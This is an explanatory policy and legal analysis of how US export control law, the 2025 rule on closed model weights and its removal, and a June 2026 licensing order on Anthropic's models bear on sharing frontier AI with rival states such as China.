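# Export control law and domestic politics as barriers to sharing frontier AI with rival states

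## What sharing frontier AI with a rival would involve

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the leading ones, and Chinese companies follow some months behind. The US government tries to maintain that lead, mainly by restricting the sale of advanced AI chips to China. A few writers have argued instead that the United States should deliberately share its best models with China, so that neither country gains a military advantage the other cannot answer. Even if this were wise and the two governments could trust each other, someone in the United States would still have to transfer the technology under American export control law and under scrutiny from Congress.

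### Weights, access and know-how

Training a model produces a very long list of numbers, called the model weights. Winter-Levy (2024) writes in *The AI Export Dilemma* that a system's core intelligence lies in its weights. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Most American frontier developers keep their weights private (closed weights). Some developers, including several of the best Chinese ones, let anyone download theirs (open weights).

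Closed developers rarely publish the size of their models, so an open model gives a better sense of scale. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a Chinese model whose weights were released in July 2026, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. The file is about 1.56 terabytes, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*. It would fit on a home disk drive, and a one-gigabit office connection could transfer it in roughly three and a half hours. Because sharing the file only means copying it, the giver keeps the original.

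Running a copy of the model takes many chips, which have to hold the weights in fast memory and compute with 104 billion of K3's parameters for every fragment of a word. The chipmaker AMD ran the model on eight data center chips for a minimal check that it worked correctly. Yotta Labs' *Kimi K3 Hardware Requirements* (2026) reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more for production use. A country that wanted to use the model across its economy and armed forces would need many times that number, so a state with few chips could make only limited use of the weights it received.

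Besides weights, a country could share remote access or know-how. Remote access gives away less than sharing the weights, because they stay on the owner's servers while the foreign user sends requests and receives answers. The owner can end this access at any time, but can't recall a copy of the weights. Know-how includes the source code, the training methods and the judgment of engineers who have built such models before. It spreads slowly, mostly through people working together, but a rival who absorbs it can build the next model without further help. With the weights alone, a rival has an excellent model that will gradually become outdated.

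Frontier AI technology can reach a rival through deliberate sharing, publication or leakage. Deliberate sharing, in the strict sense, is an approved transfer in which a government or company knowingly lets a particular rival have the technology. Publication makes it available to everyone, including the rival, as Moonshot did with K3. Leakage covers whatever reaches the rival without approval, such as stolen weights, smuggled chips, computing power rented in a third country, and distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the other's abilities. A Chinese laboratory might learn the same American training method from a licensed partnership, a conference paper, or an engineer who changed employers and took some files along, and the legal consequences would be very different in each case.

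### The case for sharing

Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, set out the proposal in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (April 2025). They start from the danger of the race itself. If both governments believe that whoever gets the best AI will dominate the other militarily, a country that falls behind has a reason to attack while it still can, and the race may lead to war before either country wins it.

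Proponents of sharing argue that mutual disarmament, the usual remedy for arms races, suits AI badly. Building fewer missiles frees money for schools, but a state that gives up frontier AI also gives up the medicines, science and economic growth it would have brought. Unlike missiles, a model can be shared without the leader losing the use of it, so the leader can help the laggard catch up at any time by sending a copy. If both countries obtain transformative AI at the same time, the existing balance of power survives and the motive for a preventive attack largely goes away.

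A month earlier, Goldstein and Salib (2025) had illustrated the choice in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* with a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent at mile zero, may reasonably run. Two runners side by side at the start should call off the race if they can. The example limits their case for cooperation, which is strongest when the two countries are close. By the same reasoning, a country with a big enough lead might do better to keep going.

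A promise to exchange models would not be enough, because either state could secretly develop a better model and share the inferior one, and each would suspect the other of doing so. Goldstein and Salib instead propose a joint laboratory, which they nickname OpenSeek, formed by merging a leading American lab with a leading Chinese one. Both governments would channel their AI investment into it, and it would hire the best researchers from both countries. It would train one base model and adjust it into two versions, one for each country's politics and values. The two countries would also split the computing power for running the models roughly equally, since the best model in the world is of little use to a state that can run only a ten-thousandth as many copies as its rival. As long as the laboratory stayed at the frontier, each country would know that it was at the frontier too.

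This shifts the trust problem but does not fully remove it, because each government must still believe that nobody on the other side has something better than the joint model. Goldstein and Salib reply that the two countries need transparency only about the very best systems, and that building those takes industrial facilities too large to hide easily. Their precedent is New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, though they acknowledge that its verification broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine. Because verification failed when relations soured, the treaty is mixed evidence that a similar verification system would work between Washington and Beijing.

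The April article asks both governments for money and, in passing, for "regulatory support". It does not deal with export law or with Congress.

### The case for keeping a lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from a company that competes with Chinese developers, takes the opposing view and calls for the United States and its allies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028. It argues that authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to carry out surveillance and arrests, and that powerful AI may remove that limit. It also gives a military reason for keeping the lead, which is that a government that controls a new capability could field it within weeks.

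Anthropic also worries that a close race would make companies release models sooner and test them less, and make governments hesitate to regulate. According to the paper, only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. The main constraint on those labs is computing power, both for training models and for serving them to users. Anthropic credits smuggled chips, data centers outside China, and distillation for much of their success in staying close to the leaders, and it recommends closing off all three. On this view, deliberate sharing would freely give China what its companies now have to work around the rules to get.

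Both camps dislike a neck-and-neck race, so their disagreement is narrower than it looks. Goldstein and Salib would end the race by making the tie permanent and jointly owned, while Anthropic would end it through a large American lead. Much depends on how a government behaves when it sees itself falling far behind. Goldstein and Salib expect it to consider attacking, whereas in Anthropic's favorable scenario an overwhelming American lead deters aggression. Neither side offers evidence that would settle the point, and it is hard to see what could settle it before a government is actually in that position. The size of the present gap also matters, given the footrace example. Anthropic estimates it at several months or more but calls such estimates uncertain.

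Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes a premise behind both the case for racing and the case for sharing, that the winner takes everything. It argues that models are becoming commodities and that no laboratory stays ahead for long. If so, coming second matters less, and there is less reason either to race or to give anything away to stop the race.

In Washington, the sharing proposal is well outside the usual range of opinion. After dozens of interviews in late 2024, Winter-Levy sorted American thinking on AI exports into strategies of control (keep the technology within a small club of allies), diffusion (sell it widely and fast) and leverage (trade it for concessions). The debate was about countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and none of the strategies included giving frontier models to China. There are milder proposals. In *How the US and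 China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) urged both governments in July to treat planned talks on AI governance as a way out of the contest.

### How American export control works

The main statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), gives the president authority over exports of dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. According to *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021), a study by Congress's research service, ECRA has no expiry date. Anyone hoping to share a model therefore cannot wait for it to lapse, as its predecessors repeatedly did. For most of the period from 1994 to 2018, presidents kept the controls in force with emergency powers.

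The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs the system day to day through rules called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Commerce Control List is the center of these rules. Each entry has an export control classification number (ECCN), a description of the item and the reason for controlling it. A January 2025 rule added an entry for closed model weights, ECCN 4E091, but the Commerce Department announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from GAO, Congress's audit office.

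Under *Part 734* of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), almost everything located or made in the United States is "subject to the EAR". This means only that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has jurisdiction. Whether an exporter needs a license, which is BIS's permission for a particular export, depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and its intended use. Items that are not on the control list are labeled EAR99 and can often be exported without a license. The recipient can still change whether one is needed. For example, the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations, includes separate restrictions on exports for military-intelligence users in China.

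The definition of "export" is broad. It covers any transmission out of the United States, including uploading a file to a server in Shanghai. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts, as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A conversation or a look at a screen can be enough. BIS reviewed 1,320 license applications for deemed exports in 2019, and Fergusson and colleagues report that about 44 percent concerned Chinese nationals. The rule would apply daily in a joint laboratory on American soil, where staff would need a license to show a Chinese colleague any technology that requires one for export to China.

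Unclassified technology or software that its owner has made available to the public, without restricting further distribution, generally falls outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A company may therefore need no license to post its model weights online, where people in China can download them, but might need one to send the same file privately to a laboratory in Beijing. Remote access is the hardest to fit into the regulations' definitions, because the user receives the model's answers while the weights stay where they are.

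US export rules sort destinations into country groups, and the most relevant here is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* puts both China and Russia in it, and the State Department's embargo list prevails if the two differ. Membership triggers stricter treatment in many other parts of the rules but does not ban all trade. For example, a company can store properly encrypted technology on a server in most foreign countries without this counting as an export, but this exemption does not apply if it deliberately chooses a server in a D:5 country. For some combinations of item and destination, BIS applies a presumption of denial, which means it refuses a license unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve.

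The Departments of State, Defense and Energy can each review a license application submitted to BIS and recommend approval or denial. If they disagree, the case goes to a committee of officials from those departments, then on appeal to assistant secretaries, then to the cabinet secretaries, and finally to the president. Fergusson and colleagues note that the departments must finish within 90 days and that the president has no deadline. BIS handles a large volume of applications for a small agency. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), an audit for Congress, counted 37,943 applications processed in 2023 and 585 funded positions at BIS a year later. Reviewing officials told the auditors that they had sometimes recommended denial only to start the dispute process, which let them see the full file. Exporting without a required license can bring criminal penalties under ECRA of up to $1 million and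 20 years in prison for each violation.

Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Signs Amendment to Export Control Reform Act* (2025) describes a law that has required BIS since August 2025 to report to Congress every year on applications to export to certain organizations in D:5 countries. The law, which the Senate passed unanimously, covers organizations on BIS's Entity List or its Military End-User List, two lists of foreign parties that BIS considers risky. Each report names the applicant and the recipient and gives the item, its value and the decision, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawyer Exporters Should Weigh Impact of New BIS Licensing Transparency Law* (2025). The publication also carried a warning to exporters that if a report leaked, a lawsuit would come too late to repair the damage to their reputation.

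An approved transfer of a frontier model could require a company to apply, several departments to agree or be overruled, and perhaps a president to decide. Members of Congress could find out afterwards who had done what.

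## The 2025 control on closed model weights, from issue to removal

From January 2025 to November 2026, American regulations required a license to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad, with exceptions for partner countries. BIS never enforced the requirement. Two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department told its enforcement staff to disregard it, but the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. The rule still merits close reading because, to write it, BIS had to decide which models are too dangerous to hand over and which recipients the United States would trust with them.

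BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion Rule, appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 15 January 2025, five days before Joe Biden left office. Most of its 41 pages deal with advanced chips. BIS had restricted chip sales to China since October 2022, and the rule extended chip licensing to the whole world. The control on weights, ECCN 4E091, was new. BIS issued the package as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency collects public comments. ECRA exempts export controls from the usual duty to consult the public beforehand. The rule took effect on 13 January, and companies had until 15 May to comply.

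### Why BIS singled out weights

A working AI model needs an architecture (the design of its calculations), code and weights. BIS reasoned that architectures and code are often public, or that a skilled team can reconstruct them. Weights are harder to obtain because producing them takes thousands of advanced chips running for months. A country that has the code but neither the weights nor the chips can't use the model or train its own. BIS therefore tried to control the chips and the weights.

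Weights are much harder to control than chips because a thief who obtains them once can copy them without limit and send them anywhere. BIS worried in particular that a terrorist group might gain permanent access to an advanced model's full capabilities. Developers build in safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping with tasks such as making a chemical weapon, but anyone who holds the weights can remove those safeguards more easily.

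BIS also wanted to keep the best models from the arms-embargoed countries of Group D:5, including China, and from Macau, a Chinese territory that BIS lists separately. It wrote one control to address both terrorists and rival states, although the two threats call for somewhat different policies. Excellent security at a Chinese state laboratory might reassure an official who feared theft by terrorists, but not one who feared the Chinese military.

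### Which models needed a license

BIS needed a test that a company could apply without first determining how dangerous its model was, so it used the amount of computation that went into training. ECCN 4E091 covered models whose training took 10²⁶ operations or more. A single chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need almost 8,000 years to perform that many, and 32,000 such chips would need about three months.

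BIS acknowledged that computation is only a stand-in for ability and offered to consider better measures. The practical advantage of using computation is that developers set a computing budget before training begins, so they would know in advance whether a model would exceed the threshold.

BIS set the threshold at 10²⁶ because it thought that controlling models below that level would achieve nothing. Those models were already on servers all over the world, and foreign developers had comparable ones. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

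Companies had to count later training, such as fine-tuning, toward the total, but not the work of collecting and preparing the training data. On a plain reading, a company could therefore use a frontier model to generate training data, train a smaller model on it with fewer than 10²⁶ operations (distillation), and send the smaller model abroad without a license under this entry.

Open weights were exempt whatever their size. BIS knew of no open model trained above the threshold, and it judged that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. It also saw benefits in publishing weights. For example, small research groups could study the safety of open models, and small companies had built some of the best translation software on them. BIS said this was its view for now and promised to keep monitoring the risks.

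Closed models were also exempt once open models had caught up with them. Let C be the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the most advanced published one, judged by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. A closed model needed a license only if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations and at least C:

license needed if operations ≥ max(10²⁶, C)

The license threshold stayed at 10²⁶ training operations when the strongest model with published weights had used 8 × 10²⁵. If someone published a model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold rose, and a closed model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ no longer needed a license. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was free to download.

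The open model could come from any publisher, so a Chinese laboratory that released a strong one, as Moonshot later did with Kimi K3, could raise C and thereby loosen the US control on American models.

C also determined how much extra training a developer could give an open model and still keep the result private without needing a license. The limit was 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of C, whichever was higher. With C at 4 × 10²⁶, the limit was 10²⁶ operations, equal to the original threshold for a whole model.

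The exemption compared models by training operations, although BIS described it as covering closed models that were less powerful than the best open one. Suppose an efficient laboratory publishes an excellent model that takes only 8 × 10²⁵ operations to match, while a less efficient competitor uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a closed model that performs worse. Under a literal reading of the rule, the worse model still needed a license. A company could classify its own model or ask BIS to do it, and BIS planned to rely on technical opinions from the Energy Department and the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested models.

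### Which recipients BIS trusted

The license requirement applied to every destination, but BIS made an exception for 18 partners: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the European Union. Where a company was headquartered mattered more than where its servers were. A French company could receive weights without a license in France or at its own site in Brazil, but not in China or any other D:5 country. A French subsidiary of a Chinese company could not use the exception at all.

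Recipients also had to meet a long list of security conditions, set out in the regulation's text, which is available in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. They had to keep the weights on dedicated machines in windowless server rooms, with either a roving guard at all hours or an intrusion alarm that brought a response within 15 minutes. An outside auditor had to certify the cybersecurity every year. Anyone who had worked for the government or military of a D:5 country could not have unescorted access to the data center.

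If someone could extract the weights through a connection in six months or less, the recipient also had to restrict that connection to a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. A file the size of Kimi K3's, 1.56 terabytes, would take six months to transfer at about 100 kilobytes a second, which is slower than an ordinary home internet connection. BIS gave companies until January 2026 to meet these conditions.

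A recipient outside the exception needed a license, and descriptions of the rule differ on when BIS would presume denial. The preamble, the long explanation printed before the legal text, is confusing on this point. BIS wrote at one point that it would presume denial for every application involving these weights. A page later, it limited that presumption to destinations not on the partner list and said it would presume approval for partners.

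Under section 742.6(b)(14), BIS would presume denial when the end user or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters outside the listed countries. The presumption therefore applied to applications for Chinese, Indian and Brazilian companies, but not Japanese ones. The preamble also describes a presumption of approval for partners, but the section on weights does not include it, and only the legal text changes the regulations.

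An American company that wanted to put weights on its own server in Shanghai needed a license, because the exception did not extend to China. But on the literal text, the presumption of denial did not apply, because the company was headquartered in the United States. BIS could still have refused the license, and probably would have, since the preamble applies the presumption by destination.

The new license requirement did not apply to deemed exports to permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country. A Chinese citizen with a permanent job at an American laboratory could therefore work with its weights without a license under this entry. The same would have been true at a joint laboratory of the kind Goldstein and Salib propose, as long as it had its headquarters in the United States and employed its Chinese researchers directly. A visiting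 researcher still on a Chinese company's payroll would have needed a license, as would anyone sending a copy of the weights to Beijing.

### Models trained abroad or on rented computers

Developers could easily have avoided a control limited to weights made in the United States by training their models elsewhere. BIS prevented this with a foreign direct product rule, which extends American jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology. The rule treated weights as a product of the data center where the model was trained. If the chips or servers in a foreign data center were subject to American controls, any weights above the threshold produced there were too.

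A Chinese company that trained a closed model in Malaysia on chips made by Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, would have needed an American license to move its own weights home to China, and BIS would have presumed denial. Further training on other hardware would not have changed this. BIS asserted that nobody could reach 10²⁶ operations without advanced chips, and it had found many foreign developers using chips that depended on American technology. The rule does not really explain how the United States would have detected a file moving from one Chinese server to another.

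A foreign company could also train a model on computers rented inside the United States. BIS added a warning sign, which it calls a red flag, to its guidance for cloud companies that help train a model above the threshold for a customer if the customer or its parent is headquartered in a country not on the partner list. When training ended, the cloud company would hand the weights to the customer, which might well send them to its parent abroad. BIS told cloud companies to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. If it did, the cloud company had to apply for a license or tell the customer to get one. A cloud company that didn't ask risked liability for aiding a violation.

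BIS imposed no new restrictions on remote use of finished models through apps or programming interfaces, including by users in China. It explained that controlling where the weights are physically located would let people around the world keep using American models while the weights stayed in safe places. BIS controlled the weights file but did not address know-how in this entry.

### One model and several recipients

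Suppose an American company had trained a closed model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that no open model had reached 10²⁶, as BIS believed in January 2025. The closed model's training compute would have been three times the threshold, and no exemption would have applied, so what the company could do with the weights would have depended entirely on who would get them.

| Recipient | License needed under ECCN 4E091? | Starting point for BIS's review |
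|---|---|---|
| A company based in Shanghai | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| The Shanghai company's subsidiary in Germany | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| A company based in Brazil | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| A company based in Japan, with a data center that meets the security conditions | No | None |
| The same Japanese company, with a data center that does not | Yes | Presumption of approval, according to the preamble |
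| Everyone, through a public download page | No | None |

The first and last rows are hard to reconcile. The company needed a license to send the file to Shanghai, but it could post the file publicly without one, and the Shanghai company could then download it.

Yet a private transfer is easier to make safe than a public release. BIS can attach conditions to a license, so an approved transfer could have come with rules on storage, staff and onward sharing. A public download has no security conditions, and terrorist groups can get it as easily as China can. Anyone who wanted to share a model with China but not with more dangerous actors legally needed a license, and BIS would have reviewed the application under a presumption of denial.

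Publishing one model could even have released others from control. Suppose that matching the newly published model takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations. C is now 3 × 10²⁶, so an American competitor's closed model trained on 2 × 10²⁶ operations falls below the threshold. The competitor no longer needs a license under this entry to send its weights privately to Shanghai.

The arrangement made more sense as a response to the market of early 2025. A company that has spent heavily on training rarely wants to give the result away, and BIS noted that developers kept their most advanced closed models to themselves. Business interest was already preventing much of the publication that a ban would otherwise have had to prevent. BIS was also following its usual practice for published technology. But the arrangement relied on the best models staying private, and the rule gave BIS no way to guarantee that. A laboratory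 could have published its model, for profit or on principle, without asking BIS.

### The decision not to enforce

The Commerce Department abandoned the rule in a May 2025 press release, without amending the regulations. It called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive", told its enforcement staff not to enforce it, and promised a formal rescission and a replacement. GAO later found a small difference between the two versions of the release. In the PDF, dated 12 May, the department "initiated" a rescission, and on the web page, dated 13 May, it "announced" one.

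Commerce told GAO in January 2026 that the Diffusion Rule would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of federal rules, until the department had finished a formal process to remove it. Many accounts wrongly say that the government rescinded the rule in May 2025, which is an easy mistake to make because the title of the press release contains the word "Rescission".

A developer that sent its weights to Beijing without a license in March 2026 would have broken a regulation that had not yet been repealed, and its only protection would have been a press release. The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to make risk-based decisions about whether to comply.

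BIS was slow to replace the Diffusion Rule. It had received 67 public comments on the rule (BIS, 2025), and the government's spring 2025 agenda listed a plan to rescind "portions" of it and write a more streamlined framework. BIS sent a final rule to the White House budget office on 26 February 2026 (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB*, 2026) and withdrew it about two weeks later (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026).

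### The GAO decision of May 2026

In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked GAO whether the press release counted as a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. This 1996 law requires an agency to submit each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to disapprove the rule. If the disapproval is enacted, the rule has no force.

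Commerce argued that the press release was only the first step in a longer process, so there was nothing final for Congress to review. It relied on a test that federal courts in Washington use to decide whether an agency's action is final. It also argued that how an agency uses its own enforcement staff is an internal matter.

GAO answered on 12 May 2026 and treated the two parts of the press release separately. It agreed with Commerce that Congress had nothing to review in the planned rescission, because the department had not yet taken the steps needed to rescind the rule. But GAO found that the refusal to enforce was already complete, since Commerce had not asked for comments on it or presented it as a draft, and no further step was pending. GAO also set aside the court test because it concerns when a private party can sue and has no bearing on Congress's oversight of agencies.

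The harder issue was the law's exemption for rules of internal procedure that don't substantially affect outsiders. Commerce pointed to earlier cases where GAO had applied it to changes in enforcement. In 2018, for example, the Justice Department adopted a "zero-tolerance" policy for prosecuting people who crossed the border illegally. GAO found that the policy changed only how the department used its prosecutors, not the immigration laws or the duties of the people subject to them.

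GAO found that Commerce had gone further, because its refusal to apply the Diffusion Rule to anyone had in practice lifted the license requirements for every company the rule covered. GAO saw a closer match in a January 2026 case in which the federal credit union regulator used a press statement to drop a requirement to report income from certain fees. Commerce's letter to GAO also weakened the department's case by saying that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", an effect one would not expect from an internal matter.

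GAO therefore concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and that Commerce had to submit its non-enforcement policy to Congress. The decision did not order Commerce to begin enforcing the rule, and exporters did not need new licenses because of it. In practice, the decision mattered because it meant Congress could review an agency's choice to stop enforcing an export control, even if the agency had announced that choice in a press release.

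### The formal removal

BIS deleted ECCN 4E091 on 19 November 2026, a year to the day after Warren's request, in a rule mainly about remote access to advanced chips. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires licenses for advanced chips bound for data centers that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the entry for weights and several license exceptions. Gayed (2026), in the investor newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, gives the Federal Register citation.

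BIS kept two parts of the Diffusion Rule: a license exception for companies that manufacture or store advanced chips, and worldwide American jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad with American technology. So officials had reviewed the rule and chosen what to keep by the time they removed the weights entry.

In its announcement, BIS (2026) said the new rule was meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. It said the rule was written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff. BIS did not mention model weights in the announcement. It is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

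### Why the removal was not an opening to China

The United States deleted its rule specifically restricting the export of frontier weights, but the reasons officials gave suggest that it was not trying to share AI with China. Commerce told GAO that the Diffusion Rule would have badly hurt American industry and the country's interests, and it justified dropping the rule as a way to keep the United States dominant in AI. Morrison Foerster says that the May 2025 announcement came amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies.

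The chip provisions of the Diffusion Rule help explain the protests against it. BIS gave most countries a fixed allocation of computing power for 2025 to 2027. A data center company could apply for a larger allowance in a particular country, but BIS set these allowances to keep the company roughly 12 months, or one generation, behind the frontier. American cloud companies that wanted a single approval to build around the world had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and could place no more than 7 percent in any one country not on the partner list.

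The short partner list included only 10 of the European Union's 27 members and left out Poland, Portugal and Greece, which are American allies in NATO. An application to send frontier weights to a Polish company would have faced the same presumption of denial as one for a Chinese company. BIS had expected the rule to generate only about 800 extra submissions, a small addition to its usual caseload. But that number doesn't measure the cost to a cloud company of building its data centers in a different country, or how an ally reacts to being left off the list.

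China had little to do with this dispute. BIS had left its existing chip restrictions on China and the other D:5 countries unchanged, so the new burdens on chip buyers fell mostly on other countries. When Commerce stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, it announced steps to strengthen chip controls in the same press release. The November 2026 rule that deleted the weights entry also tightened limits on Chinese access to American computing power, so the administration probably did not mean either action as a friendly signal to China.

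Officials said little about weights. They criticized the Diffusion Rule as a whole, and most of the criticism fits the chip provisions much better than it fits ECCN 4E091, which concerned few companies outside the frontier laboratories. Their public explanations don't make clear whether they considered the control on weights useless or harmful, thought other legal powers were enough, or simply removed it along with the provisions around it. The deletion applied to China as well as to Poland, so after 19 November 2026 this entry no longer restricted American companies from transferring weights to China, though other legal barriers might have.

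## The June 2026 order that treated access to a model as an export

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a license before letting any foreign national use its two newest models. The letter did not rely on ECCN 4E091, the export control entry for closed model weights, which Commerce had stopped enforcing a year earlier. The letter also went further than that entry, because BIS had deliberately left remote use of models uncontrolled when it wrote the Diffusion Rule.

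### From a voluntary review to a worldwide license requirement

Ten days before the letter, the White House had issued Executive Order 14409, which invited developers to let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. *License to Model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer, notes that the order explicitly creates no mandatory licensing. Officials had 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for deciding which models the review would cover, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane.

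On 9 June, a week into that period, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. The government had seen a preview before the release.

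The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, after the government learned of a reported weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. It was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company that it now needs a license for specified exports. BIS had sent such letters to chip companies before. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed this one, which covered exports of either model to any destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the requirement extended to some of Anthropic's own staff.

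Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including the Americans the letter did not cover. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a senior White House official who called the controls "a last resort" after hours of asking the company to cooperate. Allies were not exempt at first. President Trump refused the British prime minister's request for an exemption, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*.

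After two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. It lifted the license requirement on Mythos 5 for organizations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Anthropic described the organizations as American and said they operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not mention Fable 5, which remained unavailable.

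Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. In return, Anthropic had promised to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the license requirement back if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. As Spencer Fane points out, the letter contained no criteria for reimposing the requirement and provided for no hearing or appeal.

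### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited a regulation, 15 CFR 744.22, and a section of ECRA, 50 USC 4817(b)(1). Neither depends on an entry in the Commerce Control List.

The regulation, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, lets BIS tell an individual company that specific exports need a license because of an "unacceptable risk" that the item will end up with military intelligence in China, Russia or a handful of other countries. The power covers any item subject to the EAR, which includes almost anything made in the United States.

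This power has a much narrower purpose. A "military-intelligence end user" is an intelligence or reconnaissance organization of a country's armed services or national guard. A "military-intelligence end use" means developing, producing, operating or maintaining certain military items to support such an organization. Lutnick used the power to impose a requirement on every foreign person, and did not explain which military-intelligence use the models would serve.

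The risk of diversion is one possible defense of the order's breadth, but it doesn't explain why the letter covered foreigners and not Americans. A license requirement for chips bound for Malaysia makes sense if a buyer there might ship them on to the Chinese army. A French user of Fable 5 could similarly pass questions along for a Chinese agency, but so could an American. BIS also reviews applications under this regulation with a presumption of denial. On the literal text, that presumption would have governed an application to let one of Anthropic's own Canadian engineers use the model.

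Section 4817 of the statute covers "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. It expressly allows interim controls, such as informing a person that a license is required, but only on technology that the government has already identified through a process involving several departments. That process must include a period for public notice and comment, according to the text on FindLaw, a legal reference site.

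The two models had been out for three days, so no comment period could have covered them by name. Commerce would need to show that it had already identified a broader category that included them. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the required process and, if not, what allowed the department to skip it. Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, on 18 June.

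Section 4817 also bars the Commerce Secretary from using it to control technology that the sanctions statute exempts. That statute protects "informational materials", such as books and films, from most government controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the most detailed published analysis of the order, says the export regulations lack this limit, which is true in general but not of controls under section 4817. If a model's answers count as informational materials, which no court has decided, the second ground would be legally vulnerable even if Commerce had followed the right process.

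### Is a model "technology"?

Export law defines technology as information, such as a jet engine blueprint, that someone needs to develop, produce or use an item. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Mayer Brown, says this was the first time Commerce had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The letter did not say which other item the models were supposedly needed to develop, produce or use.

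Weights fit the definition reasonably well, since nobody can run the model without them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls them the cleanest fit for export control. But a control on weights alone would not have affected ordinary users, who never receive a copy, and would have applied mainly to Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, adds that it might have locked out some of the researchers who could fix the government's problem.

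The model's answers could also count as technology. If Fable 5 explained to a foreign user how to build a controlled surveillance device, the explanation might be information necessary to produce that device. This theory works for some answers, but hardly for a translated menu or a corrected essay. The letter named the two models and did not mention their answers.

Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have avoided the regulations entirely through the exception for published software, because so many people could use Fable 5. This defense looks weak, since no customer had a copy of Fable 5 to pass on, and Mythos 5 was not open to the public.

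### Is a reply a "release"?

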